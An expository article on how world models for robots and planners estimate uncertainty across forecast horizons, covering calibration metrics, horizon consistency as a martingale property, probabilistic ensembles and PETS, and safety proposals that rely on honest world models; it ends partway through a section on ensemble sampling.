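# World models that report their own uncertainty consistently across time horizons

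## World models, forecast horizons and the kinds of uncertainty

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions taken in it. Engineers build world models for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs so that a machine can try an action inside the model before taking it for real. Forecasts tend to get worse the further ahead they reach, so anyone who relies on one needs an estimate of how wrong it may be, and that estimate must be reliable at both one step and hundreds of steps ahead. Researchers disagree about where the estimate should come from.

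To open a drawer with a robot arm, a planning program can propose many short sequences of movements, run each through a world model, and pick the one whose predicted outcome looks most like a picture of the open drawer. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how many steps ahead such a program can rely on the model in simulated robot-arm tasks. They took moments from successful expert demonstrations, mixed the expert's next five control steps with 100 random alternatives, and used the model to predict where each sequence would lead. They called the model reliable at a given distance if, on average, no more than a tenth of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. With five predicted steps, the model was reliable for targets five to ten steps away, while the full tasks took 16 to 53 steps.

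Much of the apparent limit of about ten steps on the model's predictions came from the planner, which scored a short predicted stretch by its closeness to a distant goal. When the team replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, and it ranked actions reliably again at that distance when its predictions extended all the way to the target. How far ahead the system can be trusted therefore depends on both the model and the planner, and an honest statement of the model's uncertainty can cover only the model's part.

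How far ahead a robot can rely on a plan also changes from moment to moment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commit While Futures Agree* that a robot moving through free space can follow a long plan without looking again, while one about to grasp something may need to look again almost at once. Their method predicts the results of several candidate plans and treats them as reliable only until the predicted results begin to spread apart faster. On 24 simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of one robot control system from 88.1% to 93.5%. Executing eight steps at a time instead of the default five reached 92.9%, so a better fixed number of steps gave most of the gain. The spread also measures how much the outcome depends on the choice of plan, not how wrong the model may be, so the predictions can all agree and still be wrong.

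### What a world model predicts

The idea is older than deep learning. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the term to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In their modern definition, a world model approximates the probability

p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action).

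The observation is the sensor data, and the reward is a number that scores how well the task is going. The state is a summary of the situation that is sufficient to predict what comes next. If the sensors measure everything relevant, the state is just the measurements. A camera misses relevant information because objects hide one another and a single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so the model has to infer a summary from the history of images and actions. This inferred summary is called a latent state, and it is a list of numbers with no fixed physical meaning.

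The horizon of a forecast is how far ahead it predicts, measured in steps or time. A model can forecast 50 steps ahead in two ways. A rollout calls the model 50 times and feeds each prediction back in as the starting point for the next, so an error at step 3 becomes part of the input at step 4. A direct forecast predicts step 50 in one pass, without predicting the steps between. Both methods aim to produce a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible outcomes at that horizon.

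Ordinary training does not guarantee that direct forecasts for different horizons are consistent with each other. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance that a tower of blocks will be lying on the table at step 20 and a 70% chance that it will be lying there at step 30. A fallen tower stays down, so at least one of these probabilities must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without observing any outcomes. Forecasts have horizon consistency when they obey the laws of probability that link one horizon to another.

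*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of world model that recur in this literature. One works on measured physical states such as joint angles, positions and speeds. It usually consists of several neural networks, each trained to output a bell curve over the next state.

The other family learns from images. Its best-known members are the Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues, which use a recurrent latent model. During training, an encoder infers a latent state from each new image, and a transition model learns to predict that state from the previous one and the action, without seeing the image. A decoder learns to reconstruct the image and the reward, which keeps the latent state from becoming uninformative. The transition model can then run without images, and the agent learns how to behave inside these imagined rollouts. Latent states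 can't be compared directly with physical measurements, so Berger and colleagues had to train an additional decoder that turns them into physical states to compare imagined motion with real motion.

### Three sources of error

A forecast can be wrong for different reasons, as a game of Jenga shows. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm with two cameras pull a block out of a Jenga tower and set it on top without knocking the tower down.

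A camera image does not fully show how the blocks grip one another. If 20 of 100 pulls that look identical on camera topple the tower, the best possible forecast from those images is a 20% chance of collapse, and another thousand hours of the same video will not improve it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or unobserved detail. What counts as aleatoric depends on the sensors. With a force sensor in the gripper, some of those collapses may become predictable.

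Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect learning, and more data could reduce it. For example, Seo and colleagues kept the arrangement of blocks in their tower fixed during their experiments, and they report that their model is unreliable on towers with entirely different arrangements. They expect more varied demonstrations to fix this.

The remaining source, model inadequacy, is easier to overlook. Suppose the top block ends up either high on the tower or down on the table, but the model can only express its forecast as one bell curve over the block's height. The best-fitting curve peaks somewhere between the two, at a height where the block almost never is. No amount of data can correct this, because no setting of the model's parameters can represent two separate outcomes.

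A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models the same way and see where they disagree. Disagreement picks up epistemic uncertainty because the models fill gaps in their data differently, so their predictions for an unfamiliar tower vary. It misses the other two kinds. Models that have all learned the 20% collapse rate will correctly agree on it, so each has to express that uncertainty in the width of its own forecast. Models that can represent only a single bell curve will agree on the same wrong curve. Berger and colleagues write that agreement indicates a reliable approximation of the real dynamics "assuming sufficient representational capacity". I think this condition matters a lot, because agreement alone can't show whether it holds.

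### What an honest forecast looks like

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it repeatedly gives the tower an 80% chance of standing ten steps from now, the tower should be standing in about 80% of those cases. Calibration is specific to a horizon, since a model can be well calibrated one step ahead and badly overconfident fifty steps ahead.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A model that always predicts the long-run collapse rate, whatever the camera shows, is calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose which block to pull. A useful model also needs sharpness, which is how narrow its predictive distributions are. Between two equally calibrated models, the sharper one is better.

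Both qualities hold only for the conditions in which somebody checked them. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions of use differ from those of training or calibration, and even a shift that looks small can matter. Li and colleagues tested a robot control system called GR00T that succeeded on 97.5% of trials in a standard benchmark. When they widened the range of the objects' starting positions by 3 to 9 centimetres, its success rate fell to 50.5%. GR00T chooses actions and does not forecast, but a learned forecaster has the same risk.

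### Why planning makes the errors worse

A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward, so the search favors such overestimates. Suppose 100 candidate plans all have a true reward of zero, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The estimates are unbiased across the whole set, but the highest will be about 2.5 on average, while the chosen plan's actual reward is zero. Searching more plans widens this gap.

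Real planners can also choose actions that lead to situations the world model wasn't trained on. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a planner that takes over briefly when a robot stops making progress. They warn that implausible actions push the world model outside its training data and "yield exploitable prediction errors". To limit this, the planner starts from the robot's own proposed movement and varies it only in directions common in recorded behaviour, 13 out of a possible 60 in one of their set-ups. They say this reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it.

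The same thing can happen to a safety filter. In their Jenga experiments, Seo and colleagues compared their method with a filter that overrides dangerous movements but doesn't account for the model's uncertainty. That filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and did not intervene at the right moment.

A world model can also overestimate reward when no planner is searching for its errors during the rollout. Berger and colleagues ran Dreamer-type models for 50 imagined steps on four simulated control tasks, then replayed the same actions in the real simulator. The imagined rewards were systematically too high. When the model received a fresh observation before each prediction, its reward forecasts were accurate, so checking one-step accuracy would have missed the problem. They suspect that imagined rollouts drift towards familiar situations that happen to have high reward, which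 would make the overestimate a bias of the model as well as an effect of selection.

An obvious defence is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. If the model understates its uncertainty at long horizons, the penalty is too small where errors have had the most time to build up, and if it overstates it, the robot avoids useful plans. A calibration check on ordinary behaviour also provides little evidence about the odd plans an optimiser finds, because the planner's own choices cause a distribution shift.

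### Safety proposals that rest on an honest world model

Some researchers want to rely on world models much more heavily than tasks with a drawer or a Jenga tower require. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. In its scheme, a world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The world model is meant to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which can be expressed as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can attach a probability with confidence.

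Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a world model include its own uncertainty, so that the safety guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. This is their answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model this well. In their example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps within the model, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls from about 90% over 100 steps to about 37% over 1,000. The calculation assumes that ε is a valid bound at every step, including the last.

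They add that any AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That may be right, but an accurate world model would not necessarily have trustworthy error bars.

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that paper, has since worked with Cohen and other colleagues on a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Its world model generates theories and weights each one by how well it fits the data and how short it is. A second component, the inference machine, answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. This averaging is meant to keep the system from overlooking possible harms. Suppose two equally short theories fit the data equally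 well, but one gives an action a 40% chance of causing harm and the other gives it none. Ordinary training may happen to settle on the harmless theory. The average is 20%, which is enough for a cautious guardrail to block the action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these inference methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

The latest version comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest predictor as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", meaning that its answers depend on its data and prior assumptions, and never on their possible effects. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its outputs. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous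 predictor, because serious harm would require it to understate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether a recipe would yield a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the surrounding software withholds the answer.

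The 2026 argument measures safety against the best conclusion one could draw from the available data and assumptions, but that conclusion can itself be wrong about the world. The argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, and Bengio and colleagues note that a model can be honest in their sense even if it cannot represent the truth. Such a predictor would have no hidden agenda, but its stated probabilities could still fail to match what happens. Whether they match is an empirical question about calibration that the proof does not settle.

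### Four views and four questions

Researchers have tried four ways to get trustworthy uncertainty from world models. Some estimate uncertainty for a single step and carry it forward through the rollout. Some predict each horizon directly and train the forecasts to agree across horizons. Others train the model to report its own confidence, and still others use observed outcomes to correct its reported uncertainty afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether carrying one-step uncertainty forward gives the right long-range uncertainty, whether agreement between horizons shows that a forecast is right, whether a calibrated model stays calibrated when conditions change, and whether today's large generative models produce calibrated forecasts.

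## How calibration and consistency across horizons are measured

Settling any of these disagreements requires metrics that show whether a forecast's error bars match its actual errors. A small example, worked out by hand, shows what each metric detects and misses.

Suppose a drone tries to hover over a mark while gusts push it back and forth along a line. At each step it closes a tenth of its distance from the mark, and then a gust moves it:

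x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise.

Here x is the drone's distance from the mark in metres, and the noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1. The drone's position h steps ahead follows a bell curve with mean 0.9^h x(t) and variance 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81^(h−1). The effect of each gust shrinks by a tenth per step, so its contribution to the variance is multiplied by 0.9², or 0.81. The variance is 1 at one step, 1.81 at two steps and 3.00 at four. It levels off at 5.26, where the starting position no longer matters. A model that has learned the process perfectly gives these distributions.

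Two flawed models serve as comparisons. The overconfident model halves every standard deviation, as if the gusts were half as strong. The long-run model is perfect except when predicting four steps ahead, where it gives the long-run distribution, with mean zero and variance 5.26, wherever the drone is now.

### Scores at a single horizon

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. For an interval of k standard deviations either side of the mean, it is

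coverage = (number of forecasts with |y − μ| ≤ kσ) / (number of forecasts),

where y is the outcome, μ the forecast mean and σ the forecast standard deviation. For a calibrated bell curve, coverage is 68% at one standard deviation and 95% at two. The overconfident model's one-sigma coverage is only 38%.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) also reports the error-to-spread ratio, which is the mean absolute error divided by the mean forecast standard deviation. For calibrated forecasts that follow a bell curve, this ratio is √(2/π), or about 0.80. A ratio of one therefore means that the stated standard deviations are about 20% too small, although it could be mistaken for a perfect match.

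Coverage checks one interval width at a time. The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks all of them together by recording where each outcome landed within its own forecast:

z = F(y),

where F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below y. An outcome at the forecast's median gets z = 0.5. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the z values fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. Too many values at both ends mean that the forecasts are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean that they are too wide. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) traces this check to a 1984 suggestion by the statistician Philip Dawid, and notes that passing it guarantees the right coverage for intervals between any two quantiles of a continuous forecast.

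A forecaster can pass the PIT check and still be biased every time. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes an "unfocused forecaster" whose forecasts lean too high or too low with equal probability, so the two biases cancel when all the z values go into one histogram. A stricter standard, auto-calibration, rules this out by requiring that whenever a model issues a particular forecast, the outcomes follow that forecast's distribution. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) describes it as the strongest notion of calibration that uses only forecasts and outcomes. It is hard to check in practice because a model may rarely issue the same forecast twice.

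For events such as a tower falling, a common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|,

where group b holds n_b of the N forecasts, p_b is its average stated probability and f_b is how often the event happened. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance a hundred times and the event happens 80 times, then gives 60% a hundred times and it happens 60 times. The ECE is 5 percentage points. The analogue for numerical forecasts averages the gap between stated and actual coverage over all interval widths, and for the overconfident drone model it comes to about 20 points. The ECE does not reward sharpness.

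The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards calibration and sharpness together:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least as large as the outcome y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The second form is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the quantity being forecast. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probabilities.

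The table gives all these scores for the drone's position four steps ahead, averaged over a long flight.

| Model | Stated standard deviation | One-sigma coverage | Error-to-spread ratio | PIT values in the two outer tenths | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.73 m | 68% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.98 m |
| Overconfident | 0.87 m | 38% | 1.60 | 52% | 1.06 m |
| Long-run | 2.29 m | 68% | 0.80 | 20% | 1.29 m |

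The long-run model matches the perfect one on every calibration measure. Similarly, weather forecasts based only on historical averages pass the PIT check in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019). The CRPS distinguishes the long-run model from the perfect one, but it also ranks the overconfident model above the calibrated long-run one, because using the drone's current position improves the score more than narrow error bars worsen it. A good CRPS is therefore not evidence of calibration.

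### Why each horizon needs its own score

If a drone model reports standard deviations that are twice the correct size at short horizons and half the correct size at long ones, its one-sigma coverage is 95% at short horizons and 38% at long ones. When half the test forecasts are short and half are long, the pooled coverage is 67%, almost exactly the 68% of a calibrated model.

When the CRPS is averaged over horizons, the distant ones count most, because even the perfect model's score rises from 0.56 metres at one step to 1.29 metres in the limit. The ranking of models can also depend on the horizon. A model that gave the long-run distribution at every horizon would score worse than the overconfident model up to nine steps ahead and better from ten steps on.

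Singh found a severe version of this in a published world model for a four-legged robot. The model consists of five predictors and uses their disagreement as its measure of uncertainty. Correct one-sigma coverage required multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at the first step, by 31 over the first 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps, so no single correction factor could work for all three.

The same disagreement was a good indicator of where the errors would be larger. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 means both put every case in the same order. Yet one-sigma coverage at 100 steps was 4.6%. Both results are possible because rank correlation depends only on order, which stays the same if every standard deviation is multiplied or divided by ten.

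A planner that only has to choose the safer of two routes needs uncertainty estimates that rank the routes correctly, but one that must keep the risk of a collision below 1% also needs estimates of the right size. Singh points out that a planner that subtracts uncertainty from reward can compensate for a constant scaling error by adjusting the weight of the penalty, but not for an error that grows with the horizon.

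A high rank correlation may also reflect very little skill, because errors usually grow with the horizon, so counting steps ranks them fairly well. In the drone example, the perfect model's standard deviation depends only on the horizon, so it ranks errors no better than a step counter does. Singh therefore used a step counter as a baseline, and the disagreement beat it at every horizon from eight steps on. Singh's results all come from one robot with one gait and one dataset.

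### From single steps to whole paths

Suppose a model predicts a drone's position with a calibrated 90% interval at each of ten horizons. If misses at different horizons are independent, the chance that the drone stays inside all ten intervals is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A safety engineer who expects the drone to stay inside all ten would be wrong about two times in three.

The drone's misses come in clusters because a strong gust at the first step displaces it for many steps. Whole-path coverage is therefore higher than the 35% that independent misses would give. For bell-curve errors with intervals centred on the forecast, Šidák's inequality implies that whole-path coverage is never lower than it would be under independence. For other kinds of error, it can be lower. If each of the ten intervals misses on a different tenth of occasions, each has 90% coverage but no path stays inside all ten.

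In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) describe how to use sampled rollouts to build a band for the whole path. For each sampled path, the forecaster divides the deviation from the centre at each step by that step's spread, then takes the largest result. The 90th percentile of these largest deviations sets the band's width at every step, in the same units. This gives the right band if the model is right, so they recommend checking the coverage on real data the model has not seen.

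*Think Before You Forecast* (2026) applies the same idea to actual past errors, a form of conformal prediction, using four pretrained forecasting models and a horizon of 96 steps. Across two ways of scaling the errors, 88.3% to 90.2% of whole paths stayed inside the 90% bands. Each band covers a single measured variable, so the 90% level does not apply to all the variables together. *The Simulacrum* (2026) warns that step-by-step intervals can contain the full path substantially less often than their stated level, and instead proposes training a network on its loss at the worst horizon.

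Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that the distributions at individual steps do not determine the probability of an event that depends on several steps together. In the drone example, the chance that the next two positions together exceed their forecast by more than 4 metres is 3.1%. Someone who had the correct distribution for each step but assumed that the steps were independent would calculate 0.9%. Sampled rollouts avoid this assumption because each one contains both steps, but two-thirds of the recent forecasting models that Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed produce only single values or separate distributions for each step.

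Scores computed one horizon at a time can't detect this kind of error. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) show in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* that swapping predictions between test cases at a single horizon can change the predicted paths without changing any horizon-by-horizon statistic. They also trained 19 types of neural network on 11 datasets and compared models with nearly equal accuracy. How much two models disagreed about the shape of a path was largely unrelated to how much they disagreed at individual horizons, and some models predicted changes in opposite directions.

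Whole paths also need their own calibration check. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) notes that the PIT result for single numbers has no direct equivalent for forecasts of several numbers at once. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) justifies reducing each path to one number, such as the drone's greatest distance from the mark, and running the PIT check on that. This checks calibration only for the chosen feature.

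### Two forms of horizon consistency

Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes. Horizon consistency compares forecasts with each other, and it comes in two forms.

The composition form concerns forecasts made at the same moment. Chaining two two-step forecasts must give the four-step forecast:

p₄(y | x) = ∫ p₂(y | z) p₂(z | x) dz.

In words, the model considers every position z that the drone might reach after two steps, forecasts two more steps from each, and weights the results by the probability of z. The perfect drone model passes. Its two-step forecast multiplies the current position by 0.81, and doing so twice gives 0.6561, which is 0.9^4. The variances also fit:

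1.81 + 0.6561 × 1.81 = 3.00.

The first 1.81 is the variance from the last two gusts. The other term is the variance from the first two gusts, which has shrunk to 0.81² = 0.6561 of its original size by step four.

Composition is a fair test only if the state contains everything relevant to the future. Suppose the state is a single photograph of a ball that is equally likely to be rolling left or right at one metre per step. The correct two-step forecast puts the ball two metres to the left or two metres to the right. Chaining two of these forecasts discards the ball's direction after the first, so it gives a 50% chance that the ball is back where it started after four steps. The correct four-step forecast puts the ball four metres to the left or right, so a model that gets both direct forecasts right still fails the test.

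The revision form avoids this problem. It concerns successive forecasts of the same moment, for example Monday's, Tuesday's and Wednesday's forecasts of where the drone will be on Thursday. Changes between them must be unpredictable. If P_t(A) is the probability that the model gives at time t to some event A at the target moment, then

E[P_{t+1}(A) | everything known at time t] = P_t(A).

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A forecaster who gives the tower an 80% chance of standing but expects to lower that to 70% in a minute should give 70% now. The forecasts for the ball also have this property. In two steps an observer will know which way the ball is rolling, and the two possible later forecasts average to the current one.

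*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) treats the martingale as the gold standard for how forecasts for a given date should change as that date approaches. *MQTransformer* (2020), a paper on forecasting demand, gives the total amount of change that the martingale property requires. If an event's initial probability is π, the sum of the squared revisions until the outcome is known must average π(1 − π). For a tower with an initial 80% chance of standing, that is 0.16. A model whose sum averages 0.40 reacts to noise, while one whose sum averages 0.05 either reacts too little or started out less certain than it should have been.

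A similar rule applies to the drone. Over the four steps to the target moment, the successive changes in the forecast mean have variances of 0.53, 0.66, 0.81 and, when the outcome arrives, 1.00. These add up to 3.00, the variance given in the four-step forecast.

### Neither property implies the other

The overconfident model shows that consistent forecasts can be badly calibrated. Halving every standard deviation divides every variance by four, so the two-step variance becomes 0.45 and the four-step variance 0.75. The forecasts are still consistent, because chaining two two-step forecasts gives the four-step variance, 0.45 + 0.6561 × 0.45 = 0.75. But the model's one-sigma coverage is 38% at every horizon instead of 68%.

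The long-run model shows the reverse. Over a long flight it is calibrated at every horizon, including four steps, but its forecasts are inconsistent with each other. If the drone is now 3 metres from the mark, chaining two of the model's two-step forecasts gives a four-step forecast with mean 1.97 metres and variance 3.00, while its direct four-step forecast has mean zero and variance 5.26. The model also fails the revision test, because anyone who knows how it works can predict how its forecasts will change. If the drone is 3 metres out five steps before the target moment, the forecast mean starts at 1.77 metres, drops to zero one step later, and returns to 1.77 metres on average one step after that.

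A stricter definition of calibration also requires consistency. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) considers a sequence of forecasts of one outcome and requires each forecast to be right given all the earlier ones. It proves that a sequence meets this requirement if and only if it is a martingale when the actual outcome is added as the final entry. A model can therefore be calibrated but inconsistent only if its calibration is checked separately at each horizon, and consistent but miscalibrated only if its revisions are compared with its own expectations rather than with actual outcomes.

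The overconfident model illustrates the last point. Its revisions are unpredictable under its own probabilities because it predicts small gusts and small revisions, but real gusts are twice as large as it predicts. Wilkinson and Ferro propose a test that detects this mismatch before the final outcome is known. The test draws a random value from the later forecast, treats it as the outcome, and computes the PIT of the earlier forecast. For the overconfident model, only 58% of such draws from the three-step forecast fall within one standard deviation of the four-step forecast made a step earlier. An older test by the economist William Nordhaus checks only single-value forecasts. The overconfident model passes it because its forecast means are correct.

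*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives an even simpler example of a forecast that is consistent with itself. A forecaster predicts the next toss of a coin using the share of heads so far, and this forecast is a martingale under its own probabilities. But after three heads in three tosses, it gives tails a probability of zero. Under a scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the stated probability, the penalty is then infinite if the next toss is tails. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count changes the forecast for heads to 87.5%, and this method has a better expected score under that rule for every coin that can land on both sides.

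### Stability scores measure something else

A separate line of research measures how much successive forecasts of the same moment change. A company that has ordered supplies based on one forecast may have to pay for every revision. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these measures. The Flip-Flop Index, for example, adds up the sizes of the changes between successive forecasts, subtracts the difference between the highest and lowest forecasts, and divides by the length of the sequence. It penalizes reversals, regardless of whether the forecasts are accurate. If the stated chance of rain goes 80%, 60%, 40%, 20%, the index is zero, the best possible score, even if it then rains.

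A forecaster that never revises does even better on such measures. A drone model that always predicted a position 10 metres from the mark would be completely stable but almost always wrong. *Forking-Sequences* (Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which failing to revise a forecast does harm. When a heat wave approaches, raising a forecast of electricity demand from 45 to 65 gigawatts lets the grid operator start reserve plants, while leaving it at 45 can cause blackouts.

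Making forecasts more stable can violate the martingale property. Wilkinson and Ferro analyse a forecaster who dislikes large changes and so moves only halfway from the old forecast to the best current one. If the best forecast jumps from 0 to 2 metres and stays there, this forecaster gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75 metres. The smaller changes improve a stability score, but each rise can be predicted from the one before.

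Some smoothing is still worthwhile when a model's revisions are partly noise. Potosnak and colleagues averaged forecasts of the same date made on different dates, which typically reduced volatility by 10% to 13%, depending on the type of network, with no loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on a score that combines accuracy with stability, which reduced the variance of its forecasts for the same moment by 15.8%. Its squared error rose by 3.9% one step ahead but fell by up to about 6% at nine to twelve steps. Gains like these suggest that the original models were revising too much. A stability score alone can't establish this because, unlike the martingale property, it doesn't provide a target for the right amount of revision.

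### Overlapping trajectories are not independent evidence

All these measures need many forecasts and outcomes, but forecasts taken from one long recording can overlap. If an evaluator starts a four-step forecast at every step of the drone's flight, two forecasts that start one step apart share three of their four gusts, and their errors have a correlation of 0.74. As a result, 1,000 successive four-step errors give an estimate of the model's average error that is only about as precise as one from 250 independent errors. The overlap also undermines standard statistical tests of PIT values, which assume that the values are independent. Wilkinson and Ferro's conditions for independence require the forecaster to know each outcome before making the next forecast.

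Longer horizons leave fewer non-overlapping stretches of data for testing. Singh's robot data consist of ten 20-second episodes with 50 readings per second. They contain about 6,000 stretches of 400 steps, but only 20 that do not overlap, and Singh counts only those. The two episodes held back from training in the main experiments contain four. Even if one model beats another on all four, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 1/8, the chance that four fair coin tosses all land the same way, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold with four trajectories.

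Calibration claims have the least evidence at the longest horizons. An episode of 1,000 readings yields nearly a thousand one-step errors but only two non-overlapping 400-step trajectories. Counting the robot's 45 measured variables separately doesn't help, since they move together.

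## First view: carry one-step uncertainty forward through the rollout

On this view, a world model only has to learn the probabilities for the next step. If those probabilities are right from any current position, a program can forecast the drone's position at step 100 by sampling. It draws a next position from the model's distribution, draws another from the distribution at that new position, and continues to step 100. A thousand simulated futures like this approximate the distribution at every horizon and the probabilities of events that span several steps.

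This approach has three advantages. The model learns to predict one step ahead, which is what we can check best against a recording, since one-step errors are plentiful. It can simulate action sequences that nobody has tried. All the forecasts made at one moment come from the same simulated futures, so they can't contradict each other.

The one-step distribution has to cover uncertainty from both the environment's randomness and the model's lack of data, and the two build up at very different rates over a rollout.

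### The probabilistic ensemble

The usual tool is a probabilistic ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task. Each member takes the current state and action and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. For a single measured number y, training minimises

loss = (y − μ)² / σ² + log σ².

The first term penalizes an error more when the predicted variance is small, and the second penalizes large variances. A member's average loss is lowest when σ² equals its average squared error, so with enough data σ² approaches the variance of the noise.

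Each member starts from different random weights and trains on its own random resample of the data, so the members disagree most where data are scarce. The variance of the combined forecast has two parts:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

The average variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the drone is 3 metres from the mark, where there is plenty of training data, and five members predict next positions of 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9 metres, each with a variance of 1. The means have a variance of 0.02, so nearly all of the total of 1.02 comes from gusts. At 30 metres, where no training flight went, the members might predict 21, 24, 27, 30 and 33 metres. If each still gives a variance of 1, the total is 19, of which 18 comes from the variance of the means.

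### From Gaussian processes to PETS

Researchers carried uncertainty through rollouts before they used neural networks to do it. The best-known early system is PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011. It learned the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that typically assumes similar states lead to similar next states, and whose error bars widen away from the data. At each step, PILCO replaced the exact distribution over the next state with a bell curve of the same mean and variance, then used that bell curve as the input to the following step.

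Gaussian processes learn from very little data, but the computation they need grows steeply with the amount of data, and they don't handle the abrupt changes that occur when a robot touches something well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses an ensemble of five neural networks instead. Its method, PETS, simulates 20 futures for each candidate sequence of actions and averages the predicted rewards. It then takes only the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

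PETS needed far less experience than methods that learn without a world model. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, it used an eighth as much data as one such method and 1/125 as much as another. Chua and colleagues also removed parts of the ensemble to see which mattered. On three of their four tasks, the full ensemble performed best and a single network that didn't model uncertainty performed worst. On the fourth, balancing a pole on a cart, a Gaussian process did slightly better than PETS.

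Carrying uncertainty forward also made the planner less sensitive to how far ahead it looked. When the simulated futures diverge, the average reward at distant steps hardly depends on the action, so steps the planner can't predict have little effect on its choice. With a single predicted future, those steps can still sway the choice, and performance on the half-cheetah dropped when the horizon was too long.

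These comparisons measured control performance. Chua and colleagues also scored their model's predictions by the probability it had assigned to the actual outcomes, and they plotted one-step forecasts with error bars, but they did not report coverage along a rollout. They found that the predicted variance σ² sometimes collapsed to zero or grew without limit outside the training data, where nothing in the loss constrains it. They fixed this by keeping σ² between the lowest and highest values found in training, which prevents extreme variances but doesn't make them correct.

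### Keeping one member or redrawing it at each step

PETS has two ways of choosing which ensemble member makes each prediction in a simulated future, and the choice can greatly change the forecast. Under TS∞, each future keeps the same member throughout, while under TS1 the program picks a member at random at every step.

Suppose a balloon moves along a line. At each step a random gust moves it, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a steady wind adds a fixed drift of d metres. The model has too little data to determine the wind, so its belief about d is a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. In an ideal ensemble, each member has its own value of d, drawn from that curve. After h steps, the two schemes give

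keeping one member: variance = h × 1² + h² × 0.3²

redrawing each step: variance = h × (1² + 0.3²).

A member with a drift of 0.3 metres per step pushes the balloon the same way every time, which adds up to 30 metres after 100 steps. When the program redraws the member at each step, the pushes point in different directions and mostly cancel. The real wind doesn't change from step to step, so keeping the same member gives the correct spread, which at 100 steps is √1,000, or 31.6 metres. Redrawing gives √109, or 10.4 metres.

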